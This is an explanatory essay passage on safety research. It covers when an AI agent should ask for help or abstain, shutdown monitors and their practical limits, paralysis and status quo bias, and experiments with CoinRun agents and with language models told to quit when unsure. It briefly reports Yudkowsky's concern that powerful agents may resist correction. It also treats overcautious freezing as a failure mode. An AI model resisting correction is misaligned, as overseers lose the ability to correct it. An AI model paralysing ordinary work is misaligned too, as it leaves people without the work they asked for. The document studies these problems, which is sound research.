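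In a series on AI that learns and reasons like the human brain, revised in January 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes that a well-motivated agent might want to ask for clarification in doubtful cases. But it would have to decide what counts as asking when its supervisor was drunk, confused or dead, or when it had asked a leading question. If it got those cases wrong, nothing outside its own motivation would correct it.

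Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Paul Christiano has argued that an agent that wants to be helpful would keep changing its preferences in ways people like. Byrnes doubts this because the agent's ideas of what people want and how to communicate with them could also drift. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic because he expects powerful agents to care about future outcomes in ways that conflict with accepting correction.

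The makers could avoid the regress by taking the decision to ask away from the agent. A simple monitor could shut the agent down at a doubtful case and print out its internal state, leaving the programmers to decide what the case was worth. The monitor wouldn't need any concept of a programmer. Byrnes doubts that programmers would have the staff, speed or tools to interpret the output every time. An agent that wanted to explain itself could make its state much clearer, but the programmers would then be relying on the same motivation that the monitor was supposed to check. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* adds that a company that keeps pausing its AI to examine it may lose to a careless competitor that lets its AI run.

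### Paralysis and the status quo

A cautious agent may find that almost every new plan looks harmful under at least one reading. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 under all of the agent's 100 readings, and that each reading independently has a 5% chance of giving a plan a negative score. Only about one plan in 170 will have no negative scores. Adding more readings makes it more likely that one of them marks a real danger, but it also leaves the agent with fewer acceptable plans.

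Byrnes thinks paralysis is usually a safe way to fail, except in emergencies where the agent has to act, such as a fire on an aeroplane it is flying. An agent that sometimes froze could still do useful work, such as inventing new technology. But if it always froze, its programmers would presumably keep reducing its caution until it did something, and the remaining caution might not be enough to make it safe.

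These rules can also favour the status quo. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and would go around a giant pot of gold just as it goes around lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important part of the solution.

Armstrong accepts that his penalty adds some status quo bias. He thinks that if people can ever safely be reckless, it is when they pursue their values, not when they define them. A reader tested this by pointing out that people in an imagined world, where everyone was happy but nobody could conceive of liberty, could use the same rule to avoid becoming like us. Armstrong replied that he was trying to work out the values of actual people, not of others they might have been, so their present values deserved a special place. He also said that fixing these values would still allow changes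 that sacrificed some of them for a greater overall gain.

This argument supports protecting the makers' values more than it supports preserving their present circumstances, since they built the diamond maker to change something. If they use doing nothing as the reference point, they also have to decide what "doing nothing" means for an agent that is already running a diamond press, because abandoning the press halfway through a batch could be worse than finishing.

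### Noticing unfamiliar situations and responding to them

Byrnes separates the problem of detecting an edge case, where the agent's concepts start to break down, from the problem of deciding what to do about it. He is cautiously optimistic that a fairly simple monitor could detect such cases, because detection wouldn't require understanding them. He knows of no good way to decide what to do about them.

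Recent experiments suggest that even detection can be difficult. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes work that Czempin and colleagues published in 2026 using CoinRun, the game in which agents learn to run to the right because the coin was always there in training. When the coin moved, the agent could ask for help at any step, and a mentor would then play the rest of the level. The researchers compared several ways of deciding when to ask.

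More sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked when even its most probable action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer it went without finding the coin. The second method works only because running past the coin does no harm. Plaut rates all the methods as moderately successful at best, and suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is too subtle a change for the usual detectors. A few extra neutrons in a diamond would be an even subtler change.

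Language models acted more safely when told to quit if they were unsure that they could proceed safely. In 2025, Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 models on 144 tasks that required tools, and another model rated the results for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. Telling the models that they could quit raised average safety by 0.17. A more detailed instruction to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely raised it by 0.40 and reduced helpfulness by only 0.03.

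So the rule had little downside in practice, even though it sounds as if it should paralyse an agent. However, the researchers didn't test a safety instruction without the option of quitting, so the improvement may have come from the reminder about safety. They also used a single set of tasks and an evaluator that could reward caution only about dangers it recognised.

Plaut also reports two theoretical results on a problem he illustrates with two actions, one leading permanently to heaven and the other to hell. An agent that can learn only by trying them cannot safely find out which is which. In 2025, he and his colleagues proved that an agent can learn in such environments by asking a mentor whenever its situation differs too much from those it has seen before. Both its average loss compared with the mentor and the proportion of steps on which it asks fall to zero over time. The proof assumes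 that the agent can transfer what it learns in one state to similar states.

Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent without a mentor, which can either follow the policy it learned in training or abstain for a reward of zero. It begins by trying its policy in states close to familiar ones and abstains in very unfamiliar ones, where a mistake could lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. Given enough time, its average reward approaches that of the best possible choices between acting and abstaining. They assume that states arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that rewards change gradually as states become less familiar.

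Both results need an accurate measure of how far apart two states are. An anchored agent that measured distance in its old model would find no difference between carbon-14 and ordinary carbon, so it would never ask or abstain. In the new model, it could measure distance in several ways. A radioactive diamond is almost identical to an ordinary one in its chemistry but very far from it in the radiation it emits. To choose the right measure, the makers would have to know that they cared about radiation.
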